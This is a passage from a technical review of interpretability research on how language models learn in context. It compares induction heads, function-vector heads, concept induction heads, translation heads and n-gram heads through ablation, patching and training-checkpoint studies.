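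The study counted the top 2% of heads on each score as the model's induction heads and FV heads. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The top 2% is only one head in the smallest model, two or three in the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, and 20 to 24 in the models with the most heads. A 15% overlap is therefore at most three or four heads, and the lack of overlap in a very small model is weak evidence that the groups are separate.

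FV scores and induction scores are still correlated. In most models, FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads were at about the same percentiles for FV score. FV heads tended to be slightly deeper in the network than induction heads.

The correlation between function-vector (FV) and induction scores distorts ablations that remove many heads. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so an FV head at the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score ranks roughly 50th to 100th. An ablation of the top 10% of heads by induction score would therefore include it, while an ablation of the top 2% would not. In the larger ablation, any loss of accuracy would be attributed to induction, even if the head contributed through its FV role.

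### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this problem by protecting the strongest heads of the other type:

1. Rank all heads by induction score and, separately, by FV score.
2. Protect the top 2% by FV score.
3. Go down the induction ranking, skipping protected heads, until the list contains the number of heads to be removed.
4. Mean-ablate the listed heads and measure few-shot accuracy.
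5. Repeat the procedure with the two rankings swapped, and again with random heads.

They removed between 1% and 20% of heads. Without exclusion, removing FV heads did more damage than removing induction heads, which did more than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the damage from removing FV heads and from removing induction heads converged, as one would expect if the two sets increasingly overlapped.

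With overlapping heads excluded, removing induction heads had almost no effect. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it had about the same effect as removing random heads. Removing function-vector (FV) heads still lowered accuracy substantially, even though the strongest induction heads remained. Results were similar with zero ablation and with substituting another head's output. Yin and Steinhardt concluded that FV heads are the main drivers of few-shot in-context learning, especially in larger models.

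However, the comparison favours FV heads. An FV score measures how much a head's output raises the probability of the right answer in few-shot tasks, whereas an induction score measures only where a head attends on random tokens. Heads selected for their effect on 26 few-shot tasks are likely to matter on 19 similar ones. Also, 32 of the 45 tasks are abstractive, which puts induction heads at a disadvantage.

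Exclusion also cannot separate two functions within one head. If a protected head contributes by matching and copying, that contribution still counts toward the FV group. The results are good evidence that a high induction score alone does not make a head important for few-shot accuracy, but much weaker evidence that FV heads do not use induction.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that heads with both induction and FV properties produced effects that earlier ablation studies attributed to induction heads. This is plausible for large ablations but less so for small ones. Crosbie and Shutova brought Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a letter-pattern task near chance by removing only about 10 heads. A group that small would contain hardly any top FV heads if the overlap resembled that in the 12 models. Tasks that depend on repeated letters may need induction more than tasks about capital cities or antonyms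 do.

Model size could account for other differences. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) tested models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters on the tasks that Todd and colleagues had assembled, and reports that removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt performance more than removing random heads. In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, with 70 million parameters, induction heads and function-vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy.

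### The opposite pattern in token loss

Olsson and colleagues had measured ICL by the token-loss difference, not by few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations with this measure on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a public collection of training data. In models with 345 million parameters or more, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing FV heads did. With the same models and exclusion procedure, removing FV heads had reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did.

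The finding resolves much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 study. Induction heads can account for a large part of the benefit a model gets from longer text and still contribute little when the model answers a question after ten examples.

The effect of scale is less favourable to the 2022 account. As models grew, the gap between FV heads and induction heads widened for few-shot accuracy and narrowed for the token-loss difference, so induction heads became less important relative to FV heads on both measures. In the smallest models, neither type affected the token-loss difference much more than random heads did. This is surprising because Olsson and colleagues had their best evidence for induction heads in small models. However, they used attention-only models and held attention patterns fixed during ablation, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

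The trend with scale also does not clearly appear in average FV scores, which did not rise steadily with model size. They were very low in Llama 2, one of the two largest models, and highest in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters. Those two have unusually large heads for their size, with 256 and 128 dimensions, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that larger heads may carry stronger function vectors. In Pythia 2.8B, whose heads have 80 dimensions, adding the function vector to shuffled prompts did not restore accuracy. Since the models differ in head size and architecture as well as parameter count, scale may not be the only cause of the trend.

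### From induction head to FV head

Yin and Steinhardt then scored the heads of the seven Pythia models at eight training checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off or declining slightly. FV heads appeared at around step 16,000, and their scores rose gradually until the end of training. With only eight checkpoints, these steps are approximate, but the gap between them is large.

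The team also followed individual heads and found that many of those that ended training as strong FV heads had early induction scores as high as those of the heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores later fell as their FV scores rose. The team found no head that changed in the opposite direction. The final induction heads had low FV scores throughout training.

Two conjectures could explain why induction scores fall in heads that become function-vector (FV) heads. According to the **precursor conjecture**, induction is a simpler version of the FV mechanism. Models learn induction first, use it to develop the more effective FV mechanism, and then stop using it in the heads that have switched. According to the **mixed-role conjecture**, FV heads combine induction with another mechanism. Their induction scores would fall because their attention serves several purposes, even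 though they still perform induction some of the time.

The precursor conjecture fits the order in which the heads appear and the one-way change from induction heads to FV heads. But some FV heads had low induction scores throughout training, so not every FV head has to start as an induction head. Induction heads might still have to exist elsewhere in the network before any FV head can form.

The one-way pattern is also weaker evidence than it seems. FV heads appear much later than induction heads, so they have less time to change into the other type. The team also started from the strongest heads at the end of training and traced them back, which cannot show how many early induction heads became FV heads and how many became something else. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) used a more informative method, screening every head afresh at each checkpoint. In Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE,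 induction appeared early, but the heads responsible for it changed substantially over the rest of training, and even dominant heads stopped performing induction. Losing induction behaviour is therefore common, and becoming an FV head may be only one possible outcome.

Yin and Steinhardt consider the mixed-role conjecture harder to reconcile with their ablations. They argue that if FV heads depended on induction, those without significant induction scores should matter less, yet removing them did substantial damage. But the ablations spared only the top 2% of induction heads. FV heads just below this threshold may still have higher induction scores than 90% of the heads in the model, so the experiment did not isolate FV heads that perform no induction, and the conjecture remains open.

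Few-shot accuracy began to rise around when induction heads appeared, long before FV heads appeared, and kept rising throughout training, so FV heads cannot explain the early gain. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may have produced the initial gain and FV heads the later ones. Part of the gain may also have nothing to do with learning from examples. The team measured accuracy with ten examples and did not subtract accuracy without examples, so a model that learned more capitals or French words during training would also have improved.

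Observing more checkpoints would not settle whether FV heads need induction heads to form. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see how FV heads develop without them. Researchers have since come close to that test by training models with less incentive to copy.

### The same comparison at 3 billion parameters

In October 2026, a second team reported the same split between the two measures. For *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues trained three models with 36 layers of computation each, all on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order:

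- The **dense model** is an ordinary transformer with 3 billion parameters and 36 separately trained layers.
- The **depth-grown model** started with four layers. At intervals during training, the researchers duplicated the four middle layers, until there were 36. The copies then trained independently.
- The **looped model** has 28 distinct layers and about 2.45 billion parameters. It runs a block of eight layers twice in every pass.

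The team computed FV scores on 29 tasks and tested few-shot performance on 19 others, scoring each answer by its word overlap with the correct one. Using ablation with exclusion, they removed 1–20% of heads. In all three models, removing FV heads damaged few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the token-loss difference.

This check is independent in that a different team trained new models on different data, but its method is less so. Kapl and colleagues took the scores, the exclusion rule and much of the task set from Yin and Steinhardt, so any bias towards FV heads in that design would carry over. They also trained each language model only once, so differences between the three could partly reflect chance.

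Even without ablation, the two measures diverged during training. Few-shot performance improved in all three models, while the token-loss difference declined because predictions improved more at early positions than at later ones. A researcher using only the token-loss difference would have concluded that the models were getting worse at ICL.

### Effects by position in the text

Kapl and colleagues also measured how ablation changed the loss at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens, which helps explain the split. If removing some heads raises the loss by $\delta_{50}$ at token 50 and by $\delta_{500}$ at token 500, then

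$$\text{change in token-loss difference} = \delta_{50} - \delta_{500}$$

Removing heads does not change the token-loss difference if it raises the loss equally at tokens 50 and 500. In an invented example, removing FV heads raises the loss by 0.30 at both tokens, so the difference stays the same. Removing induction heads raises the loss by only 0.05 at token 50 and 0.15 at token 500, but the difference falls by 0.10, even though removing the FV heads harms predictions more at both tokens.

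With 9% of heads removed, removing FV heads did more damage than removing induction heads soon after the start of the text, but the damage from removing FV heads then largely levelled off. The damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. It eventually became the larger of the two in the grown and looped models, but not in the dense model, where FV heads remained more important for predicting later tokens as well.

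In this dense model, induction heads contribute more than FV heads to the improvement between early and late tokens, but less to the accuracy of the late predictions, so the claim that induction heads drive the token-loss difference should not be extended to late-token accuracy. Removing FV heads also makes ordinary text harder to predict from the early tokens onward, which suggests that they do more than represent the task in a few-shot prompt.

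### Greater reliance on induction heads

Removing larger shares of induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the dense model, on both few-shot performance and the token-loss difference. FV heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance in all three models. The relative importance of the two head types therefore depends on a model's design and training as well as its size.

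Stronger induction heads may partly explain the grown model's greater reliance on induction. The grown model finished training with higher prefix-matching scores and lower FV scores than the dense model, yet it did better on the few-shot tasks, so the average strength of either head type is not a reliable guide to few-shot ability. The looped model's prefix-matching scores were close to the dense model's, so stronger heads cannot explain why it also relied more on induction.

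Kapl and colleagues interpret the results as showing that models that reuse computations across layers have a general bias towards learning from context. In a separate test, they trained small models to label images of handwritten characters. Each model could either memorise a character's label or read it from examples in the same sequence. After long training, the grown and looped models had kept more of their ability to use the examples than a 12-layer dense model had. But the grown model performed much like the four-layer model it started from, so its preference for context may come from starting with few layers.

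Depth growth builds a deeper model by duplicating layers, so it also lets researchers trace where induction heads came from. The team did this for the 12 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores (the top 2%) in the finished 3-billion-parameter model. All 12 descended from four heads in the original four-layer model. Two of those four already had high scores before the first duplication, and 10 of the 12 final heads descended from them. The other two had low scores at first, and their descendants developed induction behaviour later. Duplicating layers thus spread copies of a few early induction heads through the network, and the copies then trained separately.

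The 12 strongest FV heads in the grown model emerged later and had more varied origins. They descended from eight heads, two of which accounted for six of the 12. These two were not the ancestors of the main induction heads, and they were one layer deeper. This fits the view that FV heads and induction heads are largely separate, but it does not rule out the precursor conjecture, because the ancestors of the FV heads may have performed induction early in training.

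## Concept induction heads in translation and paraphrase

In a few-shot translation prompt, a function vector can specify that answers should be in English, but not which word to translate, because the vector is the same for every query. Some other component must bring that word's meaning to the position where the model writes its answer.

An ordinary induction head is poorly suited to translation. Suppose a tokenizer splits a French word into four tokens and its English translation into two. The head can find the first French token and raise its probability, but the next token should be English. A later layer might translate what the head copied, as Olsson and colleagues guessed, but the four French tokens do not correspond one-to-one with the two English ones. Once the model has written the first English token, the head has nothing to copy, because that token does not occur earlier in the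 prompt.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, describe heads that avoid this problem by copying the meaning of a whole word. They call these concept induction heads, and they call the ordinary kind token induction heads. They found both in the open models Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

The name "dual-route" comes from a psychological theory of reading aloud, in which people recognise familiar words as wholes and sound out unfamiliar ones. Brain injuries can damage either route and spare the other. A person with deep dyslexia may understand the word "canary" but read it aloud as "parrot", whereas a person with surface dyslexia can read only by sounding words out. Feucht and colleagues looked for two similarly separable routes in language models.

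### A score for each kind of copying

Take the word "waxwing", the name of a bird, and suppose that a tokenizer splits it into "wax" and "wing". Neither piece refers to the bird, so the model has to assemble the meaning from both. When the model is about to repeat the word, a token induction head should promote only "wax", the next token. A head that carries the meaning of the whole word should also make "wing" more likely. The concept-copying score tests for this by patching the head's output from one prompt into another:

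1. Run the model on a prompt that contains "waxwing" and later reaches a point where the model should repeat it. Save the head's output at that point, before the model has produced either token.
2. Run the model on a new sequence and substitute the saved output for the head's own output at one position.
3. At the following position, measure how much the substitution raises the probability of "wing".

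For a word whose first two tokens are $c_1$ and $c_2$, the score of head $a$ is

$$\text{concept-copying score}(a) = \text{average over words of } \left[ P(c_2 \mid a \text{ patched}) - P(c_2 \mid a \text{ not patched}) \right]$$

The token-copying score replaces the word with random tokens and measures the rise in the probability of the next random token at the patched position. Feucht and colleagues did not use the rise in the probability of "wax" for either score, since both kinds of head could cause it. They also checked whether heads promoted the second of two random tokens. These effects were weaker than the effects on real words, which suggests that concept induction heads do more than copy short runs of tokens.

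Both scores are causal, unlike the prefix-matching score. But the concept-copying score is indirect, because the patch changes one position and the effect is measured at the next. The patched information can affect the prediction of "wing" only if later layers move it to that next position, so the score may miss concept induction heads near the end of the network.

The measured effects are also tiny. In Llama-2-7B, the best head, head 1 in layer 14, scored 0.0011, a rise of about a tenth of a percentage point, and the second-best scored about a tenth of that. Scores this small are enough to rank heads but not to show that the heads matter when a model performs a task. The case for concept induction heads therefore depends on the experiments in which the team removed them or moved their outputs between prompts.

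The two rankings selected largely different heads. Token- and concept-copying scores were negatively correlated in Llama-2-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B. Few heads, if any, had a strong effect on both random tokens and the later tokens of words.

### Attention to the end of a word

Positions cannot attend to later ones, so the vector at "wax" contains nothing about "wing", and only the last token of the word can represent the bird. A head that copies meanings should therefore attend to the last token, while a token induction head should attend to the first, because that is the next token to copy.

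Feucht and colleagues measured both kinds of attention and found that heads with high concept-copying scores tended to attend to the ends of words. In Llama-2-7B and the other models, the relation between attention and causal score was noisy but statistically significant. It was about as strong for concept copying as for token copying, where earlier research had already established the link, so the attention test supports the existence of both types of induction head roughly equally well. A few heads in every model seemed to do both kinds of copying.

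The team used public training checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia to follow the models' strongest heads over time. Concept induction heads learned to attend to the ends of words gradually, throughout training. They do not seem to require much training in verbatim copying, since *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that they also develop in a model trained with less incentive to copy.

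### Removing each set of heads

To find out what the heads contribute, Feucht and colleagues gave the models numbered lists of ten words. In the translation task, the prompt listed ten French words, then the English translations of the first nine. It ended with "10." and the model had to supply the last translation. Other versions asked for synonyms, antonyms, capitalised words or exact copies. For exact copying, the lists contained either English words or nonsense items made from random tokens, such as "any insp".

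In every version, the model can easily find the right word by matching repeated tokens, because the number "10." appears earlier in the prompt, just before that word. The versions differ mainly in whether the model must then carry over the exact tokens or the meaning.

The team ranked the heads by each score and mean-ablated increasing numbers from the top. They reported accuracy as a share of the intact model's. In Llama-2-7B, the two ablations had nearly opposite effects:

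| Task | Token induction heads removed | Concept induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Accuracy collapses | Largely intact |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Much smaller losses | Accuracy drops quickly |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

This is stronger evidence than a comparison with random heads because it rules out general damage as the explanation. Each ablation spared the task that the other ruined. If concept induction heads were simply more important to the model overall, removing them should have damaged nonsense copying as well.

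A model can still copy English words after either ablation because it has two ways to do it. It can reproduce "windowpane" token by token, or it can copy the meaning and then spell out the word. Nonsense has no meaning to copy, so copying it depends on the heads that copy tokens. A translation shares few tokens with the original, so translating depends on the heads that copy meaning. Feucht and colleagues conclude that the two sets of heads work in parallel. If so, ablating both sets together should stop the model from copying English words, but the separate ablations don't test this.

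The separation was less clean in the other models:

- **Llama-3-8B** seemed to use both kinds of head for the capitalisation tasks.
- **OLMo-2-7B** became worse at copying nonsense when the team removed its concept induction heads, possibly because the two sets overlap more in this model.
- **Pythia-6.9B** became worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms when it lost its token induction heads, although it could still copy and capitalise English words fairly well.

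Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result. They suggest that the two mechanisms may be partly fused in this model because it was trained on far fewer tokens, 0.3 trillion compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. Less training cannot fully explain the overlap, because OLMo-2 was trained on many more tokens than Pythia and its two rankings also shared more heads near the top than those of the Llama models.

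In a smaller test on Llama-2-7B, with 256 prompts per task, the team grouped words by their number of tokens. Removing concept induction heads damaged translation less when the French word was a single token, so token induction heads may be able to help when one token stands for the whole word. The difference between the two sets of heads was clearest for words of two or three tokens. Studies that use only single-token words, as much work on few-shot tasks does, are therefore poorly suited to telling the two kinds of head apart.

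### From verbatim copying to paraphrase

A model that can still copy meanings after losing its token induction heads should reproduce a text in different words. Feucht and colleagues asked the models to repeat a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire*. The intact models copied it exactly. With its top 32 token induction heads removed, Llama-2-7B kept most of the content but replaced "in many cases" with "many times", changed the word order and dropped "not without pleasure".

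Something similar happened when the team had the models copy a short Python loop that collects every second item of a list. Without its token induction heads, Llama-3-8B wrote a one-line expression that does the same thing. It had evidently kept what the code does but lost its exact form. None of the other three models produced equivalent code.

The team generated these individual examples by random sampling, and the paraphrases varied in quality. Pythia's version of the Nabokov sentence said only that the narrator had reread his comments and agreed with them. Pythia copied nearly word for word when the team removed 16 heads instead of 32 and supplied more of the sentence at the start. A gradual loss of precision fits the dual-route account, but it also fits a less specific explanation, that a damaged model falls back on generating plausible text about the same subject.

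The models also had more trouble reproducing a whole list of English words than one would expect from the accuracy figures. With 32 token induction heads removed, Llama-2-7B wrote sentences that used the words, Llama-3-8B copied the list but left out the numbers, and OLMo-2 and Pythia copied none of the words. In the scored task, the prompt already supplied nine of the ten answers and the numbering. After the ablation, then, the models can still copy English words when the prompt makes the format clear, but not always when they must start the list themselves.

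### Moving a word between translation prompts

Removing heads can show that translation needs them, but not what information they carry. To study that information, Feucht and colleagues adapted a method from *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024). In that paper, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues patched the model's internal state from one translation prompt into another. In one experiment, the source prompt translated a word from German to Italian, while the prompt that received the patch translated a different word from French to Chinese. They patched each layer in turn to see at which depth the patch changed the word, the language or both. They also averaged a word's representations from several languages and found that a model could express the result in another language.

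Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of concept induction heads rather than the whole state. The source prompt for Llama-2-7B contained five Spanish words with their Italian translations, followed by "niño", Spanish for "child". The receiving prompt had the same format, but with a different word to be translated from Japanese into Chinese. At the last position of the receiving prompt, the team replaced the outputs of the concept induction heads with those from the Spanish-Italian prompt, and did so again for each token the model generated.

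The model then wrote "child" in Chinese. The patch had changed the word but not the output language, so the heads must have carried the meaning in a form that the rest of the model could express in Chinese. The effect was strongest with about 80 of the model's 1,024 heads. The gap between translation and nonsense copying in the ablations was also widest at about 80, so both experiments give roughly the same size for the group. Results were similar for Llama-3-8B and for two other sets of languages.

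The scoring was somewhat generous. The team counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected word, formed part of it, or was a synonym. This should not affect the main conclusion much, since even a fragment of the Chinese word for "child" would have to come from the patch.

Function-vector (FV) heads had a different effect. When the team moved these heads' outputs from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian one, Llama-2-7B still translated the German word, but into English instead of Russian. In translation, a function vector therefore helps to determine the output language, while concept induction heads supply the word's meaning. This also explains why removing FV heads damaged the list tasks that models cannot do by exact copying. Without the task information, a model can have a word's meaning but no basis for choosing between translating it and giving its opposite. Because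 translation fails when either set of heads is removed, the ablations alone would not have separated the two roles.

However, the contrast depends on the languages. The effect of concept induction heads was clearest when their outputs were moved from a Spanish-Italian prompt into a Japanese-Chinese one, but moving FV heads' outputs between the same prompts did not make the model answer in Italian. Feucht and colleagues also note that concept patching worked least well for the languages where FV patching worked best. The evidence for the two halves of the contrast therefore comes mostly from different prompts. Concept patching may work less well in some prompts because the concept group includes some heads that also carry language. Where those heads have a strong influence, moving the group's outputs would change the language along with the word, and the test would count the answer as wrong.

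### What the heads' weights extract

If concept induction heads copy meanings, their OV circuits should pick out meaning from any residual-stream vector, even outside a copying task. Feucht and colleagues built what they call a concept lens by adding up the OV matrices of the top concept induction heads $C$:

$$L_C = \sum_{h \in C} W_O^h W_V^h$$

They applied the lens to the final token of "cardinals", which the tokenizer splits into "card" and "inals". The words closest to the result related to sport, the Catholic Church or birds, depending on the rest of the prompt. The vector at "inals" therefore contained the right sense of the whole word, and the heads' weights could extract it.

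A follow-up tested the same weights with word analogies. In a well-known result from 2013, researchers had solved analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave something close to "queen". Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tried this with vectors $x$ from inside Llama-2-7B, after multiplying each one by the lens:

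$$L_C\, x_{\text{Athens}} - L_C\, x_{\text{Greece}} + L_C\, x_{\text{China}} \approx L_C\, x_{\text{Beijing}}$$

An answer counted as correct if the nearest vector, among all the words in that task, belonged to the right word. Accuracy was 80% with the concept lens and 47% with the untransformed vectors. For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model with five examples in the prompt.

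A lens made from the top 80 token induction heads was better at analogies that depend on spelling, such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" giving "dancing". Both lenses could turn a singular noun into a plural, which changes the meaning as well as the spelling, but only the token lens worked for verb forms such as "search" and "searches", which differ mainly in grammatical agreement.

These results are a separate kind of evidence that the two sets of heads handle different information, because they do not depend on where the heads attend or on how the model behaves after ablating heads. The division is not perfect, since neither lens beat a lens built from all the model's heads for comparatives, superlatives and adverbs. Antonyms were unlikely to work because they have no fixed offset, as Todd and colleagues had argued. The study covered only Llama-2-7B, where the two sets were already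 most clearly separated.

### Whole sentences

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied how models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families translate whole sentences from English into ten other languages and back. They started with prompts that contained five example translations, then corrupted the examples in one of two ways. They either replaced each translation with a correct one in a different language, which removed the information about the target language, or replaced it with an unrelated sentence in the target language, so that it no longer matched the meaning of the source sentence.

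The team then scored each head by how much it could repair the damage, using essentially the same method as for FV scores. They called heads that repaired the language "language heads" and heads that repaired the link in meaning "translation heads".

Only five to ten heads stood out for either role, and largely the same heads did so in all 20 directions. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the top 5% of language heads and the top 5% of translation heads had a Jaccard index of 0.13 (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one). About 23% of each group therefore also belongs to the other, compared with about 5% for two random groups of that size. Lasnier and colleagues fairly describe the groups as mostly disjoint, though they overlap more than chance would predict.

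The team then gave the model a sentence with no examples or instruction and added the average outputs of the top 1% of heads in each group. The translations were about as good as when the prompt explicitly asked for a translation. Adding the outputs of only one group did not work. Taking the translation heads' outputs from a different language pair worked nearly as well, except when the pair involved Wolof, which the model handles poorly.

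Despite their name, these translation heads differ from concept induction heads. The added outputs are averages over many prompts, the same for every sentence, so they cannot contain the words of any particular one. They convey that the output should mean the same as the input, which makes the translation heads closer to FV heads. The alignment heads that Liu and colleagues found, which connect each new token to its counterpart in the source sentence, may be more similar to concept induction heads. None of these alignment heads appeared among the heads that Lasnier and colleagues identified in the same small Qwen model. Translation thus seems to require at least some heads that convey the task and others that retrieve the content.

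The ablations also help explain why FV patching worked for some languages and not others. When Gemma translated out of English, removing 1% of heads from the language group made it mix several languages within a sentence. When it translated into English, it kept writing English whichever heads the team removed, so English appears to be its default. If Llama-2-7B has a similar default, switching its answers from Russian to English would be easier than switching them from Chinese to Italian. That would fit the word experiments, where the clearest result for FV heads was a switch to English.

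*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) supports the finding that translation uses the same heads across languages. In Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B, the heads that mattered for translation were largely the same in 56 translation directions, although Hebrew and Hindi differed more from the rest. But the heads were not specific to translation, since removing the ten that helped translation most also weakened the models' preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences in all eight languages tested. Heads found with a translation task may therefore have a more general function, and the same could be true of concept induction heads, which Feucht and colleagues found with a copying task.

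### The overlap with function-vector heads

In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest FV score, by a large margin. The two scores were weakly positively correlated across all heads in all four models. The patching experiments separate two functions, but at least one important head in each Llama model seems to perform both.

This complicates the comparison by Yin and Steinhardt, who kept the strongest FV heads when they removed induction heads. If their ranking for Llama-2-7B put the same FV head first, they also kept that model's strongest concept induction head. Their induction score was also not designed to detect concept copying. Their result therefore applies to token induction heads and does not establish how much concept induction contributes to few-shot accuracy.

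Feucht and colleagues similarly suggest that token induction heads matter less for few-shot tasks because these tasks rarely require verbatim copying, whereas FV heads supply the task and concept induction heads supply the content. The translation experiments fit this suggestion, since they used few-shot prompts, but it is less certain for other tasks. To name the capital of Peru, for example, a model has to retrieve a fact that is not in the prompt, and it may not need to move the meaning of "Peru" to the end of the prompt when "Peru" is already the last word of the query.

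### Literal copying and translation in the same head

Olsson and colleagues had suggested that the heads which copy random tokens also translate, and that literal copying is a special case of a more flexible operation. The results of Feucht and colleagues count against the first suggestion. In four models, the heads that mattered for copying random tokens were mostly not the ones that carried word meanings, and in Llama-2-7B removing one set left the other's main task largely intact. The second suggestion is better supported, because a concept induction head also copies content from an earlier position in the prompt, though it differs from a token induction head in where it attends and what it writes. Concept copying is only one of several generalised forms of induction that researchers have proposed since 2022.

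The translation head in the 2022 paper may have been a concept induction head. On random tokens, it scored high for prefix matching but low for copying, and a concept induction head might do the same. Such a head attends to the end of the next word. Random tokens do not form words, so it might treat each token as a separate word and attend exactly where a token induction head would, while doing little literal copying. This is a conjecture, because Feucht and colleagues did not study Anthropic's model. If it is correct, studies that choose heads by prefix matching alone sometimes remove concept induction heads too.

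Differences in training might also explain part of the disagreement. The timing of the phase change in the 2022 study implies that its large models trained on a few hundred billion tokens. Pythia-6.9B, in which removing token induction heads also damaged translation, trained on a similar amount, about 300 billion. Literal copying and translation may have shared more heads in the 2022 models than they do in models trained on more tokens.

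## Matching on longer sequences, hidden context and functions

Concept induction heads are one of several mechanisms that match and then copy, as ordinary induction heads do, but differ in what they match or copy. Others match more than the current token before they copy, and one appears to copy an operation, such as adding 1. If these are versions of the same mechanism, induction covers many more tasks than literal repetition.

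### Matching two tokens

The rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] is ambiguous when different tokens have followed A. Consider this invented text, treating each word as a token and ignoring the commas: "iron door opens, glass door slides, glass door slides, iron door". At the last "door", an induction head that matches one token finds three earlier occurrences of "door". "Slides" followed two of them and "opens" followed one, so if the head attends equally to all three, it favours "slides". A head that matches both tokens of "iron door" finds only one earlier occurrence and favours "opens", the right continuation.

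In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the term "n-gram heads" for heads that match several tokens. They trained models on strings from artificial languages. A randomly generated automaton with 4 to 12 states defined each language, and each state allowed between one and four next symbols. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one language. The test languages did not appear in training, so a model could learn their rules only from the prompt.

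In a transformer with eight layers and one head per layer, three heads appeared to work together:

1. The head in layer 2 attends to the previous token, so each position now holds its own token and the one before it.
2. The head in layer 3 also attends to the previous position. The vector there already describes two tokens, so each position now has a record of the two tokens that preceded it.
3. The head in layer 5 compares the two most recent tokens with these records and attends to whatever followed the same pair earlier.

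The layer 5 head did not seem to attend to symbols based on which state of the automaton produced them. The predictions of a larger, 12-layer transformer also looked more like counting than like inferring the automaton. The comparison used total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. Over the first 100 symbols of each prompt, the transformer's predictions were 0.21 away from those of a simple model that counts what followed the last two symbols, 0.31 from those of an algorithm that infers the automaton, and 0.36 from the true probabilities.

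Akyürek and colleagues did not report removing the layer 5 head to see whether the model needed it. They tested the idea from the other direction, by building n-gram heads into RetNet and GLA, two architectures that replace standard attention with a cheaper recurrent form. The built-in heads attend equally to every token that followed a match. The table gives the distance from the true probabilities over whole prompts, where an ordinary transformer scored 0.203:

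| Built-in heads | RetNet | GLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.392 | 0.624 |
| Matching one token | 0.310 | 0.302 |
| Matching one and two tokens | 0.229 | 0.211 |
| Matching one, two and three tokens | 0.217 | 0.207 |

Heads that match two tokens closed most of the remaining gap to the transformer, and a third token added little.

The heads also helped with ordinary text. When Akyürek and colleagues replaced two layers of a 340-million-parameter transformer with n-gram heads and MLPs of the same total size, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) fell from 16.96 to 15.82. In GLA, heads matching a single token lowered perplexity by 0.11, and heads matching one to three tokens lowered it by 0.41. Longer matches are useful for predicting natural language, but these results do not show that trained language models make them. A transformer that had already learned good n-gram heads should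 have gained less from extra ones. Adam Scherlis's replication of the 2022 work is better evidence that models learn longer matches, because matching on two tokens explained a little more of an induction head's effect than matching on one.

### Partial matches

The longer the match a head requires, the less often it finds one. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, prove that a two-layer transformer can avoid this problem by weighting each earlier position according to how well its context matches. In a simplified form, the probability of token $m$ is

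$$P(m) = \frac{\sum_{s:\, x_s = m} e^{\beta n_s}}{\sum_s e^{\beta n_s}}$$

Here $x_s$ is the token at an earlier position $s$, and $n_s$ is the number of places at which the $k$ tokens before $s$ agree with the last $k$ tokens of the prompt. The parameter $\beta$ reflects the scale of the attention weights. With $k = 2$, the text about doors gives these weights:

| Candidate for the next word | Occurrences | Tokens matched | Total weight if $e^\beta = 10$ | Total weight if $e^\beta = 1.5$ |
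|---|---|---|---|---|
| "opens" | 1 | 2 | 100 | 2.25 |
| "slides" | 2 | 1 | 20 | 3 |
| All other words | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

With the larger value of $\beta$, "opens" has a probability of 79% and "slides" 16%. With the smaller value, the two partial matches outweigh the exact one, so "slides" rises to 27% and "opens" falls to 20%. As $\beta$ grows, the circuit approaches strict matching on both tokens. A single head can therefore combine exact matches with weaker evidence from partial ones, which helps when the prompt is too short to contain many exact matches.

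The proof shows only that such a circuit is possible. D'Angelo and colleagues also trained transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the last $k$ tokens determine the probabilities of the next one, and report that the models developed the attention patterns the theory predicts. If large language models develop the same patterns, one-token and two-token matching are the same mechanism with different values of $k$ and don't need separate names.

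### Heads that supply hidden context

In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) looked for matching on longer sequences in models pretrained on natural text. They arranged eight random tokens in four orders and repeated each of the four chunks eight times in a shuffled sequence of 256 tokens. Every token had several successors, depending on the chunk. For example, "c" is followed by "a" in the chunk "b c a" but by "b" in the chunk "c b a". In a harder version, the chunks formed larger repeating groups.

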